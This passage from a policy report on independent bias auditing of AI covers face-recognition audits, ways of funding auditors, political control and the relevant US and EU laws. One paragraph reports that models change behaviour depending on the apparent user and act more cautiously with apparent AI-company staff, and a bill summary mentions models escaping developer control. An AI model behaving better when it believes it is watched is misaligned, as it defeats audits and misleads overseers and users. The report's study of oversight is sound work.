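| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. This is good evidence that publicity works, but not proof. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, which might also have been improving. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have tuned their programs to similar ones.

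Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, with particular attention to skin tone, gender and age, and had also improved the classifier. Curating the data was therefore part of the remedy, but outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from it. IBM tested its new version on politicians' portraits that it had collected itself and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The outside test found 17.0%. Different pictures and settings may explain some of the gap, but customers who relied on IBM's figure would have expected far fewer mistakes.

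The auditors didn't need permission, because anyone could buy access to the companies' products. They did have some ties to the industry, since Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm. Some of the products are no longer available. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that inferred gender.

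The US government has run much larger tests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers send NIST working copies of their face-recognition software, and NIST runs them on government photographs that the developers have never seen. In December 2019 it published results by demographic group for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million pictures of more than 8 million people.

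In many of the algorithms NIST tested, false positives, in which the software treats two different people as the same person, were 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. With a hundredfold gap, a million comparisons of different people might produce ten false matches in one group and 1,000 in another. Algorithms developed in the United States tended to have high false positive rates for Asian, African American and Native American faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. NIST's scientists took this as a hint that more diverse training data could help, but they had not examined any algorithm's training data.

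The test photographs are secret, so developers can't train on them. Buyers can compare products because every algorithm is tested on the same photographs. But developers choose whether to take part, and Amazon did not submit its system for the 2019 report. NIST reorganised and renamed the programme in 2023 and continued to publish results by demographic group.

These tests suit independent auditors unusually well because anyone can count a face-recognition program's errors, whereas people don't agree on what a chatbot's correct answer about immigration would be.

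### Four ways to appoint and pay auditors

Most current proposals for outside auditing concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but their arrangements could also apply to bias.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | Who grants access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body or publicly funded academics | A government agency or research funder | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law compels it; nobody for products on public sale |
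| Pooled fund | A non-profit that runs the fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with charities | The developer, on terms agreed with the fund |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a list the state approves | The developer | The developer, by contract or because a law requires it |
| Liability insurers | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The developer, as a condition of cover |

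The best argument for public auditors is that they have no client to lose. They can publish a bad result, repeat the test every year and study harms that no company would pay to have measured. Opponents doubt that governments can keep up. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, favours private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed.

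A pooled fund would leave auditing to the private sector but stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company each year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

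Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. The Gujarat pollution experiment supports their proposal more directly, because it also paid auditors from a central pool, and those auditors reported more truthfully. But the regulator in Gujarat could make plants take part. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to set up the fund with the first members and money. A company that disliked the assessors could presumably stop contributing, unless a law prevented it.

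Sony's FHIBE image collection for testing bias cost about $760,000, excluding staff salaries. At that price, one contribution of $10 million would pay for about 13 such collections, so cost alone doesn't explain why so few independent test sets of that quality exist.

Licensed private verifiers have attracted the most political support. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public learned of several hacking incidents involving AI models in 2026 because the developers chose to disclose them. They want the government to license outside experts, called independent verification organisations, and expect demand for their work to draw engineers and auditors out of the AI companies. Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, which campaigns for this model, adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government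 could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice.

The developer usually still picks and pays the verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this the central flaw of such schemes. By the definition at the start of this section, the verifiers would be carrying out commissioned audits, even though they are called "independent".

The threat of losing a licence is more likely to offset that incentive if failures come to light often. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might work for years before one exposed it. Bias is easier to check, because a regulator could repeat a paired test of a hiring tool the following week and compare the results, as the technical staff did in Gujarat. Licensing might therefore work better for bias than for the dangers its supporters have in mind, if someone pays for the repeat tests.

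To address the same weakness, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies to disclose financial ties, and they recommend standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

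Their proposal also grades audits by how much assurance they give. At the first of four levels, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The methods for the top two levels don't exist yet. A similar scale would help readers of bias audits, who can't easily tell whether "audited" means a week of queries or an inspection of the training data. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so some of them could gain from it.

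The Institute for Law & AI would replace the verifier with a liability insurer. If the law made developers buy insurance, an insurer that overlooked a danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, but warn that AI risks may be too widespread and interconnected to insure like car accidents. Freedman and Hadfield think independent assessment has to come first, because insurers can't price catastrophic AI risk without it.

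A more basic difficulty with bias is that insurers care about claims rather than harm. Suppose a biased tool wrongly rejects 40,000 applications, but only four of the applicants find out, sue and win $50,000 each. The insurer loses $200,000, so it would rationally spend no more than that to prevent the bias. Stereotyped portrayals may produce no successful claims. Insurance would work better where one lawsuit can cover thousands of applicants.

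None of the four arrangements is best for every kind of audit. Public or pooled funding seems better for testing products that anyone can buy, because the auditor needs money more than the developer's cooperation. Inspecting training data requires access to the developer's systems, and a licensed firm with secure facilities may get more access than a university, especially if the developer can't choose the firm.

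### Political control over public auditors

A public auditor can be independent of the company it tests and still depend on whoever sets its budget and instructions. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST, the agency that published the 2019 face-recognition results, had sent new instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute (Hendrix, 2025, *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*). The scientists were to remove terms such as "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" and prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

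More than 200 researchers signed an open letter that month. They affirmed a scientific consensus that AI can worsen discrimination and called on governments to identify and reduce the harm. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, a signatory, told Hendrix that they wrote it partly for people who sit on grant panels or advise legislators and need to show that the concern is well founded.

The letter is evidence of wide agreement that the problem exists, but it doesn't establish which tests or remedies are right. An interest in ideological bias can also be legitimate, since users of both parties have perceived a left-wing slant in popular models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, another signatory, called that a fascinating research problem, but said nobody can study it if scientists aren't allowed to discuss bias in language models. He also noted that the first Trump administration's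 order on AI treated bias as a concern, and that the Biden administration kept that order in force.

Britain narrowed its public auditor's remit in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has technical staff and tests leading models, so it has much of what a bias auditor would need, but it lacks a mandate to audit for bias.

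Private funding doesn't remove political pressure. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that companies accept the evidence of bias but worry about conflict with the administration if they act on it. An auditor whose clients sell to the government might share that worry.

A legislature could reduce the risk of political interference by fixing a public auditor's budget for several years and specifying in law which groups it must test for, much as discrimination law already lists the groups it protects. Funding several universities and agencies would also help, because the others could still report if a minister silenced one. The auditor could also publish its results against several targets, such as women's share of chief executive jobs and their share of the population, which would be harder for a government to slant than a single pass mark.

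Choosing which biases to audit remains political, however, because someone has to decide whether a public auditor spends its next million dollars on bias involving accents, caste or political parties.

### Pay, expertise and countries without their own auditors

Good auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A public body would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world to recruit those people.

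Bias audits of finished products need a smaller team. Facchini's investment test and the two face-analysis studies each had one or two named researchers, who needed skill in designing comparisons more than experience building large models. Chiodo's standard seems more appropriate for an audit of how a developer filtered its pretraining data, where the auditor must understand the code and know which records to ask for.

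The shortage is worse outside rich countries, and this matters for bias because local people are more likely to know the local stereotypes. The most widely used tests, such as BBQ, come from the United States. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. For each project, it looked at who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models.

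In some projects, Africans supplied data or labour for tests that outsiders had designed. In others, they led the design but were at most partly independent, because they could not run or continue the tests without resources that someone else controlled. In a third group, they controlled at least some of the resources but had too few to expand or continue.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute had a similar experience when it joined an international test of AI agents in 2025. Its researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, and the final report credits them as co-authors. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Adan and colleagues found that in all three published joint tests by the network of national institutes, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Their study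 covered only projects with enough public documentation, so it may have missed some that were more independent.

Free credits from an AI company would let more people run tests, but the company could withdraw them. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a charitable grant for as long as it lasts, but only partly controls company credits. A public fund that wanted tests of caste bias in India or ethnic bias in Kenya would therefore do better to give local teams multi-year grants than to ask them to translate American questions.

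### What any outsider needs

Checking a claim about training data requires inside access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports two objections. The first is that auditors who work and socialise with staff may come to see them as friends, which Lilian Edwards of Newcastle University calls a recipe for "cultural capture". The second is that Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, but Edwards expects political and commercial interests to influence what it redacts.

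Chiodo adds that auditors mainly need to talk to people, so giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. To check a claim about curated data, they would want to ask whoever set the filter's threshold what else that person had tried.

Auditors with private access would also still need to test models from ordinary accounts. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found in August 2026 that leading models change their behaviour slightly depending on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious with people who appear to work at AI companies. A model might therefore behave better with auditors who identified themselves than with a job applicant.

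Independent auditors may need legal protection, because testing a product as an ordinary user can mean opening accounts under invented names, which many companies' terms forbid. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination in this way asked a US federal court whether they risked prosecution. The judge ruled that merely breaking a website's terms would not be a crime under the federal computer-fraud law. The company could still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

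Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models still risk losing access or receiving legal threats, and they cite calls for a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will punish research done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support one that covers only auditors who follow established good practice and doesn't remove responsibility for real damage. This condition could exclude a student or journalist with no accreditation, so its effect would depend heavily on who defined good practice.

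Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a bias auditor first needs a budget for queries. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power for their work.

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their programs after bad publicity, but no law required them to, and a less famous audit might have had no effect. New York City's hiring law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result either. A law could require developers to respond publicly to an auditor's findings within, say, 60 days, and either fix the problem or explain why they won't. The auditor would then repeat the test. For products that make decisions about people, a regulator would also need the power to suspend their use, since a company could otherwise keep giving explanations without fixing the problem.

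### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two auditing bills in California on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own system before national and international standards had settled.

| Law | Position | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Does it cover bias? |
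|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 | The company | Only where another state law requires controls against it |
| California SB 813 | Signed; voluntary | The company | Not named, but not excluded |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | The developer, from licensed firms | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | For most uses, the developer assesses itself | Yes |

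AB 1405 regulates auditors by requiring a state agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which the text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines as an audit of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The text doesn't mention bias or itself require any company to have an audit.

Registered auditors may not assess their own work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity, but reasonable pay from the client doesn't count as such an interest. They may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft of the law would have extended that ban for 12 months afterwards. The auditor must tell the client what the audit left out and which evidence was missing. This rule would have improved many of the bias reports discussed earlier. The report goes to the client, and the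 law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

SB 813 creates an official label for the verifiers that Freedman and Hadfield recommend. The same agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report to the state each year on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report its findings.

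The law covers "the risks posed by an AI system" without listing them, so a verifier could assess bias, although the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes it as a safety law. The liability shield in an earlier version, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit only counts as relevant evidence. Amendments in August also removed a proposed state commission and minimum standards, a change that the trade association BSA welcomed. Newsom signed the bill without the liability shield, although the Institute for Law & AI describes the bill as having failed. Connecticut has kept a version of the shield in a pilot under which certification by one of up to five approved verifiers helps a company in court without fully protecting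 it.

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system in which a new Commerce Department official licenses verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Developers with revenues above $5 billion that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to retain a verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time. A developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

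The bill's access provisions are much stronger than those in either California law, but it covers only catastrophic risk. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developer's control. The bill would not cover a hiring tool that rejected every Black applicant in the country.

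The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, including audits. It would not affect state rules on how employers and others use AI, so New York City's hiring law would probably survive. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in early September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two other AI safety bills that month. AI executives also signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September.

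The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with bias in training data. It classes systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. The Act sets no numerical target, so developers have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

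For most of these uses, the developer checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessment if the developer hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. Even then, the developer chooses the assessor from approved organisations and pays for the work. Europe has the most detailed duties on bias, but it relies mainly on internal audits to check that developers meet them.

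These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade federation. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same 2027 date for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring. The amendment also added Article 4a, which the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) describes as a new legal basis for using specially protected data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, to detect bias.

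Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that the amendment did not postpone. They must keep documents describing how they obtained, cleaned and filtered their training data and, where applicable, how they looked for biases in it. The EU's AI Office can ask to see these documents, but academics can't. For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to demand the training data itself, so they could check a developer's account of its curation against the data.
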